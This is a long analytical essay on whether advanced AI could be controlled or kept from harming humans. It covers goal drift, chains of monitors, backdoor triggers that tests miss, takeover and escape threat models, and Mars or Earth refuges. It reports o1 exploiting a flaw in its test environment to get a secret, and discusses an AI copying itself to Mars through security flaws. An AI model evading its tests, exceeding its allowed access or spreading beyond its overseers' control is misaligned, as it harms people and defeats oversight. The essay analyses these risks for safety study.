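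Ellen thinks error correction addresses the wrong problem. In a discussion of his essay *The Control Problem*, a commenter proposed that an aligned AI could design a successor with error-correcting codes so good that its instances would be corrupted "approximately 0 times until heat death". Ellen replied that this attributed "a magical quality" to error correction. The codes can restore a bit to its earlier value, but they can't be used to check whether a program made of correct bits will cause harm.

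He illustrates this with the layers of a computer system, where errors are harder to define, and even harder to find, at each higher layer. Spare copies let engineers repair flipped bits, and checksums let them catch damaged messages, but neither will stop a malicious program that arrives intact. Virus scanners catch some of those programs, but they won't find a hidden trigger that an attacker has trained into a neural network.

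Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also concede in the lock-in report that error correction doesn't protect against unpredictable changes "that arise from correct processing of data". An AI has to learn about the world to do its job. If its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in humans, learning may change those values, which is called goal drift.

Their main remedy is to limit the power given to AIs that have been learning for a long time. The institution could regularly reset its AIs to a state it has thoroughly tested. If a task required long experience, AIs that had learned less could supervise the experienced one and block anything catastrophic. The institution could also ask many copies with slightly different histories to judge the same question and follow the majority, which would remove drift that is effectively random.

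Even perfectly stored values need interpretation. Suppose the guard's goal is to protect humans, and after 100,000 years many people have altered their genes or replaced most of their bodies with machinery. The stored goal may not settle whether they still count as human. The institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, explain the situation and ask it to judge, but the explanation could affect the answer. So Forethought recommends waking several copies and giving each the facts and arguments in a different order. If their answers depend on the order, or if a less informed copy is sure that a better informed one has broken a rule, the institution should suspect drift.

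Tests could also miss an AI that misbehaves only when it sees something the testers can't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. The AI could easily check the factors by multiplying them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising an AI closely whenever it meets such an unprecedented input. They also suggest reading its internal computations for signs of bad intentions, which would require much better tools than people have now.

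A very cautious institution could avoid unfamiliar situations altogether by halting philosophy, technology and social change. This is why the three writers are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth. They are less sure about goal drift than about storage, because they can't identify and rule out every cause of drift. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate the internal causes.

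People might not like living under the strictest version, because their society could never change and the guard would have to watch them closely enough to prevent anyone from building a rival. If the guard's designers had made a small mistake about what people want, that mistake would last as long as everything else. But the aim here is only to keep people alive behind the wall, and stagnation helps a lot with that because an AI that never changes its technology creates far fewer new side effects.

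Ellen could still say that an AI with perfectly stable goals might harm people without noticing. He argues that monitoring one piece of code takes several others, each with its own side effects, so no AI can track everything its parts do. That is right, but the guard only needs to keep a fairly short list of conditions within safe limits, including temperature, oxygen and the poisons in people's bodies, much as a thermostat controls a room's temperature without following each molecule of air. The list would have to be long enough to cover the next chemical that, like CFCs, does unexpected damage. A sharp rise in illness would reveal many of the dangers the list left out, but that wouldn't help if the harm was too sudden to reverse.

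Ellen's point about monitors depends on how many resources each monitor needs compared with whatever it monitors. If each needs a tenth as much, even an endless chain of monitors watching monitors adds only about 11% to the resources the original system uses (0.1 + 0.01 + ...). Ellen assumes something closer to each monitor needing twice as much, in which case the total grows without limit (1 + 2 + 4 + ...). Checking something often takes less work than doing it, as with a mathematical proof, but nobody knows which case applies to a machine's effects on the living world.

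### Whether selection has anything to work on

Selection also needs variation that parts pass on to their copies. If a faulty chip draws more electricity than it should, the next chip doesn't inherit the fault, because the factory makes every chip from the same master design. An AI that built all its parts from checked master designs would leave very little inherited variation for selection to act on. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly think computer viruses are unlikely to evolve by accident if error correction prevents nearly all copying mistakes.

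They admit that some variation would remain, because AIs in different places learn different things. This variation is the most plausible way for Petillo's theory to apply. If one part of the AI learned a habit that won it more resources, other parts could copy the habit because it seemed to work, and it would spread without any bits being corrupted. The guard could prevent this by forbidding its parts to learn from one another without approval, though it would then adapt more slowly.

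Even when variation is inherited, inspectors can keep selection from spreading a harmful trait. Suppose a growth-seeking kind of part leaves 1% more copies than the normal kind in each generation. If inspectors find and remove 2% of these parts per generation, their numbers fall to about 1/28,000 of the starting level after 1,000 generations. If inspectors remove only 0.5%, the numbers grow about 140-fold. Petillo stresses that evolution operates all the time and on every part, but inspectors can also work continuously and check every part.

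The inspectors' success rate might not stay the same, though. Ellen warns that undetected faults are the ones left to grow, so inspection selects for parts that are hard to inspect, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. An inspector with a fixed method would probably lose eventually. An AI could change its methods and rebuild suspect parts from the master copies, whether or not it had found a fault. Frequent rebuilding is a better defence than inspection alone because it also removes undetected faults.

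### Do small errors add up?

Several readers of Petillo's essay denied that small errors must accumulate. One noted that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and can add backups and work well below a system's limits so that errors cancel out. Since people need intelligence to build such protections, this reader expected control to be easier for a superintelligence.

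A defender of the theory argued that control fails wherever the people in charge forgot to look, and gave Boeing as an example. After two crashes of its 737 MAX, the company and its regulator had strong reason to be careful, but in January 2024 a panel still blew out of one of its planes in flight because workers hadn't put the bolts back. The defender's claim is often true, but here small errors combined to cause one failure that killed nobody, and airlines kept it from spreading by inspecting the same panel on their other planes.

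Another critic made the same point about chip factories, where faults don't accumulate until they kill everyone at the factory. Ellen answered that factories and the economy that supplies them need living workers, so a factory that harmed too many people would have to close. A self-sufficient AI would lose that check and have to rely entirely on deliberate control. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons with today's industry, but it doesn't show that deliberate control would fail.

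One reader thought Petillo had described "an incompetent superintelligence" that hadn't devoted enough attention to finding and correcting these effects. Petillo accepted this in a literal sense, but replied that more resources wouldn't help because the task is impossible. That reply depends on step five, which is what the reader doubted.

The same reader suspected that the proof relied on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. Petillo answered that the original arguments don't rely on infinite time, or on periods too long to matter. But neither the nine steps nor the reply includes a numerical estimate of how fast selection works. Without one, nobody can tell whether the AI would fail soon enough to matter to someone designing a wall.

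Another objection is that if people can work out that an aligned AI would eventually turn dangerous, the AI can too, and because it cares about people, it would shut itself down first. A defender of the theory replied that an AI that discovered alignment was impossible might stop caring about it and pursue some other goal. That doesn't follow, because an AI that still wants to protect people can see that abandoning them would be worse than shutting down. If this objection is right, people living near such an AI would be safer from it, but it would also stop guarding any wall they relied on it to guard.

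### The Limits to Control workshop

Landry, Yampolskiy and Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the work on backup copies, were due to meet at the University of Louisville on 11–13 June 2025 to discuss what can be proved about the limits to controlling AI. Ellen helped to organise the event. According to the announcement, *Limits to Control Workshop*, Sandberg planned a talk on theoretical limits to control, subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?", and Thibaud Veron, another organiser, was to present toy models of control.

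The announcement also listed a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Veron, but they don't seem to have published it. In May 2026, the organiser's page, Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop*, still had a placeholder where the results should be. *Limits to Control*, a description of the field that Ellen last edited three weeks after the workshop, lists both the fundamental limits and the impossibility theorems as things researchers aim "to discover and verify". So the workshop has produced no public result that settles step five.

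Sandberg has also worked with Landry on a model of what they call "hashiness". A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that changing one character gives an unrelated result. If the world responded to an AI's actions like this, safe and deadly actions would be so finely mixed that no controller simpler than the world could tell them apart. If the world is mostly smoother, small changes in the AI's actions usually have small effects, and the AI can steer away from danger. The critic of Landry's terminology expected any resulting theorem to resemble Rice's theorem, which is correct but has premises too strong for us to learn much about real AI from it.

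Sandberg doesn't seem to regard reliable AI as hopeless. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he said that processes with an error rate below a certain threshold can be combined into a much more reliable process, and that something like this might happen with AI. If 101 AIs vote on whether an action is safe, and each has an independent 40% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. If each has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. A fairly small difference in each AI's error rate therefore determines whether redundancy helps or hurts. Copies of one AI would share many blind spots, so a real vote would help much less than this.

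### What would settle step five

A proof that an AI needs more control than it can have requires a way to measure control. Ellen's essay quotes a definition in which one system controls another if it can influence the other to reach the states the first system wants. Under that definition, a system either has control or lacks it, but step five compares two amounts of control.

Control theory offers a possible unit, the bit. For simple systems, the data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate of information a controller needs to keep errors from growing without limit. If an error doubles between checks, the controller needs more than one bit per check. If a thousand independent errors all double, it needs more than a thousand. Landry and Ellen could prove step five by showing that every self-sustaining AI able to guard people needs more bits than its sensors and processors can handle. They would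 also have to show that these errors would kill people, and how long that would take.

In a comment collected in *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*, Petillo reduces the dispute to an equation, *y* = *x*<sup>*a*</sup> − *x*<sup>*b*</sup>. The AI's capability is *x*, and its effect on the world is *y*, which is good when positive. The exponent *a* describes how fast the control system's power grows with capability, and *b* describes how fast the range of things it has to control grows. When *x* is above 1, the outcome is good if *a* is larger than *b* and bad if *b* is larger.

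This is much clearer than step five and shows what step five leaves out. Suppose *b* is 1.2 and *a* is only 1, but control starts with a hundredfold advantage, so the equation becomes *y* = 100*x* − *x*<sup>1.2</sup>. Control stays ahead until *x* reaches 10 billion. An AI that stopped growing before that point would remain safe, even if Petillo is right about the exponents. To rule this out, defenders of the theory would have to show that the guard can't stop growing, or that the crossing point comes before an AI is capable enough to do the job.

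Ellen expects *b* to be large because the number of possible interactions between parts grows exponentially as an AI adds more of them. Engineers avoid much of this by keeping parts separate. A thousand parts that can all affect one another form 499,500 pairs. If engineers group them into a hundred modules of ten, with only one connection between each pair of modules, about 9,450 pairs remain. Ellen would correctly object that heat, vibration and chemical leaks can also spread between modules, so the real number lies somewhere in between.

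One convincing design would refute the step, but nobody has one. Somebody would need to describe a self-repairing, learning machine, with a realistic model of its surroundings, and prove that the hazard falls fast enough for the machine to keep people safe.

Experiments could provide some evidence. Researchers could run growing populations of AI agents that copy, repair and modify one another, and measure what share of the total effort must go into monitoring to keep harmful variants rare. Suppose the share was 5% with ten agents and doubled with every tenfold increase in numbers. It would reach 80% with 100,000 agents and pass 100% before there were a million, which would be strong evidence for step five. If the share levelled off at around 10%, defenders of the theory would have to explain why bigger systems should behave differently. They would probably start with physical side effects,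 which programs on a server mostly don't have.

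## Machines that leave Earth to humans

An AI that shares a planet with people has to limit its growth for as long as they live there. This limit would matter much less if the machines grew elsewhere. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light and contains about 0.2% of the mass of the planets, so machines could leave it to people and still have almost all of the solar system's sunlight and planetary mass.

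### Moravec's long retirement

In *Robot* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined machines spreading through space while people lived comfortably on Earth. He had described many of the arrangements in his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*. In this scenario, robot companies would do nearly all the work by about 2050, and people would live on the taxes those companies paid. From about 2100, any mind that wanted to grow far beyond the human level would have to leave Earth.

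Companies would move to space because voters would heavily tax large, dangerous facilities on Earth, and because sunlight and vacuum suit machinery. A company could send a small "seed" to an asteroid and let it build a factory from local material. People who wanted to become machines would give up their legal rights and their home on Earth in return for enough money to settle in space. In *We, robots?*, a review of the book, Dewdney (1999) observes that all the book's regulations are ways of getting superintelligences off the Earth.

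Moravec didn't expect the arrangement to be permanent. In his summary of the book, "tame" superintelligences protect and support people "for a while", but the future belongs to "wild" ones outside human control. Kirkus Reviews (1998) described the human part of the story as a long retirement before the machines replace people entirely.

He was blunter in *Superhumanism* (1995), Charles Platt's interview with him for Wired. Moravec thought the trouble would start when a company went bankrupt and left its research division in space unsupervised. The result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", which would soon use up the local materials and all the available solar energy and expand towards the Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said. His dates allow humans at least fifty years of retirement, but he probably expected it to last centuries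 at most, because he thought machines in space would develop very fast.

The plan's weak point is that the wild machines could outgrow the defenders. *The Age of Robots* relies on law-abiding companies to defend the planet, because their built-in laws would require them to suppress outlaws. But it also predicts that space, with fewer restrictions and more competition, will develop faster than the Earth's tame economy. If the defenders started out 1,000 times as powerful as the wild machines and grew by 10% a year while the wild machines grew by 20%, the wild machines would catch up in about 80 years. The defenders could keep pace by expanding into space too, but Moravec expected the built-in laws to matter less there, since machines far from human voters would go on altering themselves.

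### Whether a whole population can leave

Ellen doubts that all the machines would leave. Mitchell Porter, a reader of his essay on the control problem, had objected that machines have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. A population doesn't decide as one, so something would have to coordinate its members, and those that stayed would save the resources needed for the journey and keep the mines and factories they already had. He thinks a few more decades of machines on Earth would be enough to end human civilisation.

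At 3% growth a year, the machines' waste heat would take over a century to become serious, so Ellen must be assuming much faster growth or some other harm to arrive at a few decades. He is right that emigration rarely empties a country. More than 50 million Europeans left for other continents in the century before 1930, and Europe's population still grew. Similarly, a company that sends a seed to an asteroid still has the factory that made it.

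Porter asked why people can toilet-train an infant but couldn't get a machine civilisation to stay off the Earth. Ellen answered that a child, unlike machines that no longer needed people, depends on its parents, benefits from hygiene, stops growing at adult size and does only local damage when the training fails.

Those differences explain why an aversion to using the Earth would be hard to instil in an AI and dangerous to get wrong. They don't refute Porter's point that an AI could have one. But the comparison with children covers only one individual at a time. Although parents can put up with a few children who refuse to learn, people on Earth might not survive even a few machines that refused to learn this aversion.

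Porter's other example, India's sacred cows, is about a whole society. Most Hindus don't eat beef, although they could, and the custom has lasted for thousands of years. Another reader suggested an economic reason: a family with too little land to graze a cow can still own one and let it wander over other people's land, so the custom works as a kind of welfare. If so, the custom lasted partly because it benefited the people who followed it, and machines might get no such benefit from sparing the Earth. Ellen added that a few thousand years is short by evolutionary standards, that cows need almost the same surroundings as people, and that some people in India slaughter or export cows anyway.

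The exceptions are the biggest problem for the comparison. India still has nearly 200 million cattle, so the custom protects cattle as a population even though people kill some of them. But there is only one Earth, so a single exception could end its protection. If 1,000 independent groups of machines live in space and each has a 0.1% chance per century of sending settlers back, the chance that at least one does so in the first century is 63%.

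Ellen concludes that almost every machine would have to show restraint. That would be true if nobody stopped the exceptions, but other machines might stop them. Antarctica is a closer comparison than the cows. Governments have banned mining there by treaty since 1998, and none has started a mine. They can watch one another, and the ice makes mining unattractive anyway. Machines could keep a similar rule about the Earth as long as breaking it was unprofitable and the others were willing to punish any machine that tried.

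### Enforcement by one dominant AI

A single dominant AI wouldn't need the others to agree. It could decide that all machines must leave Earth, dismantle any that stayed and destroy any that came back. This answers Ellen's point about invasive species, because machines, unlike toads, can set up a government. His worry about selection among the AI's own parts would remain, but separate groups of machines would no longer each have to restrain themselves.

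Guarding one planet is also much easier than policing the solar system. A spacecraft from the asteroid belt would probably take weeks or months to arrive, and its engine would show up against the cold of space. Machines hidden on Earth would be harder to find, especially any programs running on people's computers.

The AI's authority would weaken with distance. A signal takes about four hours to reach Neptune and more than four years to reach the nearest other star, so the AI would have to leave decisions to distant copies of itself. Those copies would learn different things and might come to disagree with it. The AI could keep most of the Sun's energy under its direct control, which would leave any rebels too weak to challenge it from within the solar system. Attackers from another star would have to bring their own energy or wait until they could collect some here.

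The drawback is that everything then depends on one AI. If it changed its mind about leaving the Earth to humans, nobody would be strong enough to stop it. Its dominance would also give it control over the sunlight, so it could ruin the Earth without sending any machines there.

### Sunlight and waste heat

The Earth receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. This is the area of a disc with the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, divided by the area of a sphere whose radius is the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 million km. An economy growing by 3% a year grows by the same proportion in about half a second.

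To use the sunlight that misses the Earth, machines could put solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. If they spread the collectors evenly inside the Earth's orbit and caught 3% of the Sun's output, the Earth would also lose 3% of its sunlight. That would cool it by very roughly 6°C, about the difference between the last ice age and the pre-industrial climate. If energy use grew 3% a year from today's level, it would take about 900 years to reach 3% of the Sun's output. Machines that doubled their energy use every year would take about 40 years.

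The machines could leave a gap for the Earth, but they would lose more light than the Earth receives. Because the Sun is a wide disc, a gap in a shell halfway to the Earth would have to be about 350,000 km in radius for the whole Sun to stay visible. About 5.5 parts in a million of the Sun's light would pass through it, some 12,000 times what the Earth receives, and the machines would lose the difference unless they caught it further out. The gap would also have to follow the Earth around its orbit. Separate collectors could do this by turning edge-on whenever they crossed in front of the Sun as seen from the Earth. The machines would still lose only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, but somebody would have to design the system to keep the Earth lit.

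The extreme case is a closed shell, often called a Dyson sphere, which catches all the Sun's light. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, whatever the machines use it for, and the shell has to radiate the heat into space. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre of the shell receives about 1,361 watts. A surface that radiates that much from its outer side settles at about 120°C.

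| Shell's distance from the Sun (Earth's distance = 1) | Shell's temperature | Effect on the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 283°C | About as much energy as now, but all as infrared, so plants die in the dark |
| 1 | 120°C | Surrounded by surfaces at 120°C, too hot for any plant or animal |
| 5.2 (Jupiter) | −101°C | Normal sunlight plus about a fifth more heat, far too hot for people |
| 24 (beyond Uranus) | −193°C | Normal sunlight plus about 1% more heat, roughly 2°C warmer |

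These figures assume that the shell's inner surface radiates as much heat as its outer one. On that assumption, letting sunlight through isn't enough to protect the Earth. A shell around the Earth's orbit would have to be enormous, or have large openings for heat to escape, to keep the people inside cool.

Some machines might want the Sun itself. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the theoretical limits on a computer's speed and memory rise with its energy, most of which is in its mass. If machines dismantled the Sun, a gap in the collectors would not help, because people would need artificial sunlight and the Earth would drift outwards as the Sun's gravity weakened. The machines would then have to work constantly to keep the Earth habitable, rather than just leave it alone.

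### A small cost to an indifferent AI

In 2024, Yudkowsky argued against the idea that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is big. He compared the Earth's share of the Sun's light, 4.5 parts in ten billion, with the same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Arnault had about $170 billion, so that share would be about $77. He could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect him to do it unless he wants to.

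The argument doesn't require an AI to hate people. An AI with any use for more energy does slightly better by taking the last of the sunlight, so it would leave Earth's share only if it had a reason that outweighed that small gain. Yudkowsky didn't expect trade to be much of a reason, since comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people an income they can live on. He also noted that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts for everyone. An AI that cared about people therefore wouldn't need a big solar system to support them, because a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth would be enough.

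The argument works only if at least one AI would try to take all the light. As an example of persistence, Yudkowsky described o1, a model that OpenAI was testing on a hacking exercise. The program that o1 was meant to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and made that copy print the secret o1 was meant to find. Yudkowsky thinks that training AIs on harder and harder problems makes them persistent, and that companies will replace any AI that settles for less.

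The example shows that an AI can be persistent about a task somebody gave it, but not that it wants unlimited energy, because a machine can work very hard at a job that has an end. Yudkowsky's better point is that even if most AIs are content with a few gigawatts, people keep building new ones, and one AI with an unlimited use for energy could take whatever the others leave. A dominant AI could prevent that, unless its own use for energy was unlimited.

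If the machines are indifferent, the Earth is safe only until its sunlight or its matter becomes worth taking. That could be 40 years after they start growing in space or 900, depending on how fast they grow. Machines that never left the Earth could do serious harm sooner. Indifferent machines would also have no reason to measure how their collectors or waste heat affected people.

### How much care is enough

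Several people replied that Yudkowsky's argument applies only to an AI that is completely indifferent to people. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a superintelligence might care about people a little even if its main goals lie elsewhere. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote Forethought's report on lock-in, largely agrees, and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, has made a similar argument. In 2023 Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most people would die because of one, which implies about a 50% chance that most people would survive a takeover.

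Arnault is a mixed example. One reader estimated that he had given about $100 million to charity, or 0.06% of his fortune, which is more than a million times the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. A critic answered that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, and that an AI would have countless other causes to choose from, such as earlier generations of AI that might want a planet of their own. Another reader replied that humans, unlike these other causes, already exist, so an AI can't avoid deciding what happens to them. This is a good reply, but it shows only that the AI would have to consider humans, not how much it would give up for them.

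As another reader pointed out, an AI that spares the Earth may give up much more than sunlight, because it also loses whatever else it could have made from the planet. The Earth contains only 0.2% of the mass of all the planets, but about half the mass of the four rocky ones, which are the easiest to mine for metal. Machines wouldn't need it for solar collectors, because Mercury contains enough material to surround the Sun at the Earth's distance with collectors weighing one kilogram per square metre. They might want it for computers, though, and the Earth's share of the planets' mass is about five million times its share of the sunlight.

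If machines can use the Sun's mass, they would give up relatively little by leaving Earth to humans, since Earth is only about three parts in a million of the material available to them. The most dangerous time may therefore come early, when machines can take Earth apart but cannot yet use anything better.

What happens to people depends as much on what the AI cares about as on how much it cares. It might keep a few thousand people in an enclosure and use the rest of the planet, or it might keep only records. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* prints an extract from a draft of one of Moravec's books, in which an expanding bubble of machine thought absorbs everything in its path, including whole alien biospheres, and preserves it as simulation. Moravec thought the inhabitants might carry on without noticing. An AI with that view could destroy the Earth and believe it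 had looked after people very well. Another reader warned that a strong but distorted concern for people could be worse than none, since the AI might remake them into something it preferred.

If an AI cared about living people on a living Earth more than about what it gave up by sparing them, the Earth could stay safe for as long as the AI kept those values. That might be millions of years, because the AI would still be giving up little and people wouldn't have to keep offering anything in return. With many AIs, the Earth's safety would depend on whether they respected one another's property. If they did, a single AI that cared could buy the Earth's share of the light and matter and protect it. If they didn't, one AI that didn't care could take that light and matter.

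### An agreement to spare the Earth

An AI that didn't care about humans at all might still spare the Earth because it had promised to. Matthew Barnett, one of Yudkowsky's critics, argued that an AI killing people for their atoms would face their resistance and break laws that others wanted to keep, on top of the work of taking them apart. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence would develop technology that made people easier to remove than to trade with.

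They may both be right about different times. While machines still depend on human factories and soldiers, people have something to bargain with, and an agreement to leave the Earth to humans would be very valuable to both sides. Once that dependence ends, the machines could break the agreement without losing anything people provide. To last beyond that point, it needs either a third party to enforce it or machines that can't easily change their commitment to it.

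Other superintelligences might give an AI a reason to leave Earth to humans. A reader suggested that an AI would spare its makers to show aliens, or other AIs it might meet later, that it could be trusted. Betraying them for so small a gain would look bad to a future trading partner. Another reader replied that to a superintelligence people are like rocks, which can't make deals, so taking their planet wouldn't show how it treats its equals. But an AI might still prefer partners that spare the weak, in case it is ever the weaker one, and even a slight reason is enough if it gives up very little by sparing people.

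This incentive would last only while the AI thought another superintelligence might exist. The reader who proposed it guessed that an AI might need millions of years to be sure it was alone, and that the Earth's atoms would matter less to it by then because it would control so much else. Both guesses favour people, but the argument is weak in the early years, when no other superintelligence is watching and the Earth is most valuable to the AI.

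An agreement among many AIs could start protecting people sooner, much as the Antarctic treaty works among governments. Its yearly chance of failure would depend on whether the others could stop the strongest party from breaking it, so it would become less safe if one AI pulled ahead. People could check part of it themselves, because satellites can already detect a 0.1% change in the Sun's brightness, far less than would cause an ice age. If the number of collectors doubled every year, people would have about five years between that first dimming and a 3% loss of sunlight. That is enough time to call for help but very little to build their own defence.

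## A settlement on Mars or a refuge on Earth

If people can't count on machines to leave the Earth alone, some people could live in a refuge. A refuge is a self-sufficient settlement, on Earth or off it, meant to survive a catastrophe elsewhere. The best-known plan is for a city on Mars, which Elon Musk has wanted to build since he founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002. In about 2012, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told Musk that AI could be a problem on Mars too.

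### What Hassabis told Musk

*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) sets the conversation in the canteen of Musk's rocket factory. Musk said that going to Mars might preserve human consciousness if Earth suffered a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

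In that version, AI is one more reason to go to Mars, but in the others it is a reason going might not help. The New York Times reported in December 2023 that Musk had described Mars as an escape from overpopulation and other dangers. According to The News International's *Elon Musk*, which retells the story, Hassabis replied that AI could come along and threaten people there too, and Musk was "speechless". The investor Peter Thiel gave a similar account to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025. In that account, according to UnHerd (2025), Hassabis said "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars", and Musk "went quiet".

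The accounts also differ on whether Musk had already thought of AI. In Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017), a summary of a Vanity Fair article, Musk gives rogue AI as one of his own reasons for wanting a "bolt-hole" away from Earth. There is no public recording, so outsiders can't tell which version is right.

Thiel added that Musk took years to absorb the point, and that "2024 is the year Elon stopped believing in Mars." He gave a partly political explanation, saying Musk feared that the US government and "woke AI" would follow the settlers. Musk's own statements don't fit Thiel's account well. In 2023, while discussing AI with Isaacson, he called getting to Mars "far more pressing" than his work on Twitter. In May 2025, a month before Thiel's interview, he told Fox News that colonising Mars was essential to the long-term survival of civilisation.

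SpaceX has since put the Moon ahead of Mars, but The Space Review says the US government was also pressing for a Moon landing at the time. Truthdig's *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars* notes that the company's share filing still lists a Mars colony as its mission. In a December 2026 interview with the magazine Tablet, Musk named uncontrolled AI, natural disasters and world war as threats to humanity, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026). He also suggested storing perhaps all of the Earth's knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, as InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026) reports.

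So Musk hasn't publicly given up on Mars. But two months earlier, he had said that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). If that happens, Mars will not be a refuge from superintelligence, even if it protects people from other dangers.

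### Hazards that travel

Distance protects well against a hazard that stays in one place. An asteroid that hits the Earth doesn't harm Mars. A pandemic could reach Mars only inside a host, and a passenger infected on launch day would normally fall ill long before landing. Anders Sandberg calls spacecraft natural quarantines for this reason in Practical Ethics' *The goodness of being multi-planetary*. He adds that the communication delay limits the spread of dangerous information, and that anyone attacking Mars from Earth would need interplanetary weapons.

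An AI can plan around all three. An investor told Fortune (2026) that a spacecraft takes about six months to reach Mars and that good launch opportunities come every 26 months. A radio signal takes only 3 to 22 minutes, depending on the planets' positions. In 2024, a laser on NASA's Psyche probe sent 25 million bits a second across 226 million km, about the average distance to Mars. At that rate, sending a one-terabyte AI to Mars would take less than four days.

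To copy itself to Mars, an AI on Earth would need a suitable computer there, and either a security flaw or a settler willing to run the copy. The signal delay would help the settlers a little. A question and its answer would take between 6 and 44 minutes, so an AI on Earth couldn't hold an ordinary conversation with anyone on Mars. But a copy running on Mars could talk to them without that delay.

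The settlers could switch off their receivers, which would reverse the arrangement of a sealed computer by putting the people inside the barrier and the AI outside. But a young settlement could hardly do this safely, because until it was self-sustaining it would depend on Earth for computer chips, medicines, spare parts and the software that runs its air supply. In 2017 Musk estimated that a fully self-sustaining city would take 40 to 100 years from the first ship, although he has since given shorter estimates. If the first ships left in 2035 and his 2017 estimate was right, the city would become self-sustaining some time between 2075 and 2135. The refuge would be ready in time only if a dangerous AI arrived on Earth after that.

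Settlers would also have more reason than most people to bring AI with them, because they would be short of workers and machines don't need air. Isaacson lists the surface of Mars among the places where Musk wants intelligent machines to work. If people on both planets bought their robots and life-support software from the same few companies, a hidden fault could kill people on both, even without any AI pursuing them. The fault would probably do more harm on Mars, where people would die within minutes if the air supply stopped.

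A self-sufficient Mars settlement would be much safer if its people wrote their own software and ignored all incoming signals. An AI would then have to send spacecraft, and the settlers would probably see them coming months ahead. They might not be able to stop the spacecraft, though, because a city of a million people would face the industry of a whole planet.

Machines that used planets for raw material might even start with Mars, because lifting a kilogram off it takes about a fifth of the energy needed on Earth.

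### Two planets with the same enemy

As with stacked barriers, a second site adds much less protection if one cause can destroy both. If two sites each face a 10% risk of destruction over some period, the chance of losing both is 1% if the risks are independent, about 5.3% if half of each site's risk is shared, and 10% if all of it is shared.

Over longer periods, it also matters whether survivors can resettle a planet after a disaster. Suppose each planet has a 0.1% chance per year of losing all its people, and survivors on the other planet take a century on average to resettle it.

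| Situation | Average time until both planets are empty |
|---|---|
| People on one planet only | 1,000 years |
| Two planets, independent risks, no resettlement | 1,500 years |
| Two planets, independent risks, resettlement | 6,500 years |
| Two planets, half of each planet's risk shared, resettlement | about 1,850 years |
| Two planets, all risk shared | 1,000 years |

Sandberg estimates that a second planet would at least halve the total risk to humanity if the yearly risk to each planet stayed the same. This estimate is cautious if the survivors can resettle a lost planet, but too optimistic if they can't. He is writing about disasters that hit one world, but he accepts that some would hit both, and says a malevolent AI is unlikely to leave one world alone. He still thinks spreading out would give people a better chance of surviving and more time to respond, particularly if they went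 on from Mars to other parts of the solar system.

The philosopher Ian Stoner has objected that people would take the threats they pose to themselves, such as war, wherever they went. Gottlieb (2019), in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, replies that a nuclear war could happen on Mars, but a war on Earth needn't break out there too. His reply is right about nuclear war, because missiles built to cross an ocean can't reach another planet. It is less convincing for AI, because a single dangerous AI built on Earth could copy itself to Mars even if the settlers never built one.

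Gottlieb also argues that even if Mars were a poor refuge, it could be a stepping stone, for instance as a place to make rocket fuel. If an AI can follow people to Mars, a stop there helps them only if they can eventually get too far ahead for it to catch them.

### Shelters on Earth

Sandberg thinks refuges on Earth would cost little compared with settling Mars, and he is unsure that space is the best use of the money. A reader of his essay argued that nothing could make Earth less hospitable than Mars, because even after a nuclear war and a pandemic, Earth would still have breathable air and liquid water. The reader added that anyone able to kill people in every bunker and submarine could easily kill a Mars colony. Sandberg replied that learning to live on Mars would produce better sealed habitats, which people could use as refuges on Earth. Another reader pointed out that nobody has built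 a self-supporting colony even in Antarctica.

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher then at Oxford, pointed out that humanity already has some accidental refuges on Earth, including government bunkers, submarines and very remote communities. A purpose-built refuge would prevent extinction only if a disaster killed everyone in those places but spared the people in the new refuge. Gottlieb cites Beckstead's doubts about refuges on Earth to argue for a settlement on Mars, whose distance should protect it against more kinds of disaster.

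Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra wrote in 2015 that such a refuge has to be isolated from whatever is happening outside and support its inhabitants until they can leave. For the worst disasters, they favoured sites that don't depend on the Earth's surface, such as those underground, under water or in space.

Alexey Turchin and Brian Green studied islands as a cheaper refuge. Small populations have survived in isolation on islands for centuries, and there are so many islands, with such varied conditions, that one might well escape a given disaster. Islands offer good protection against pandemics but are vulnerable to tsunamis and to diseases carried by birds. Turchin and Green suggested strengthening an island refuge with bunkers and a base for a nuclear submarine.

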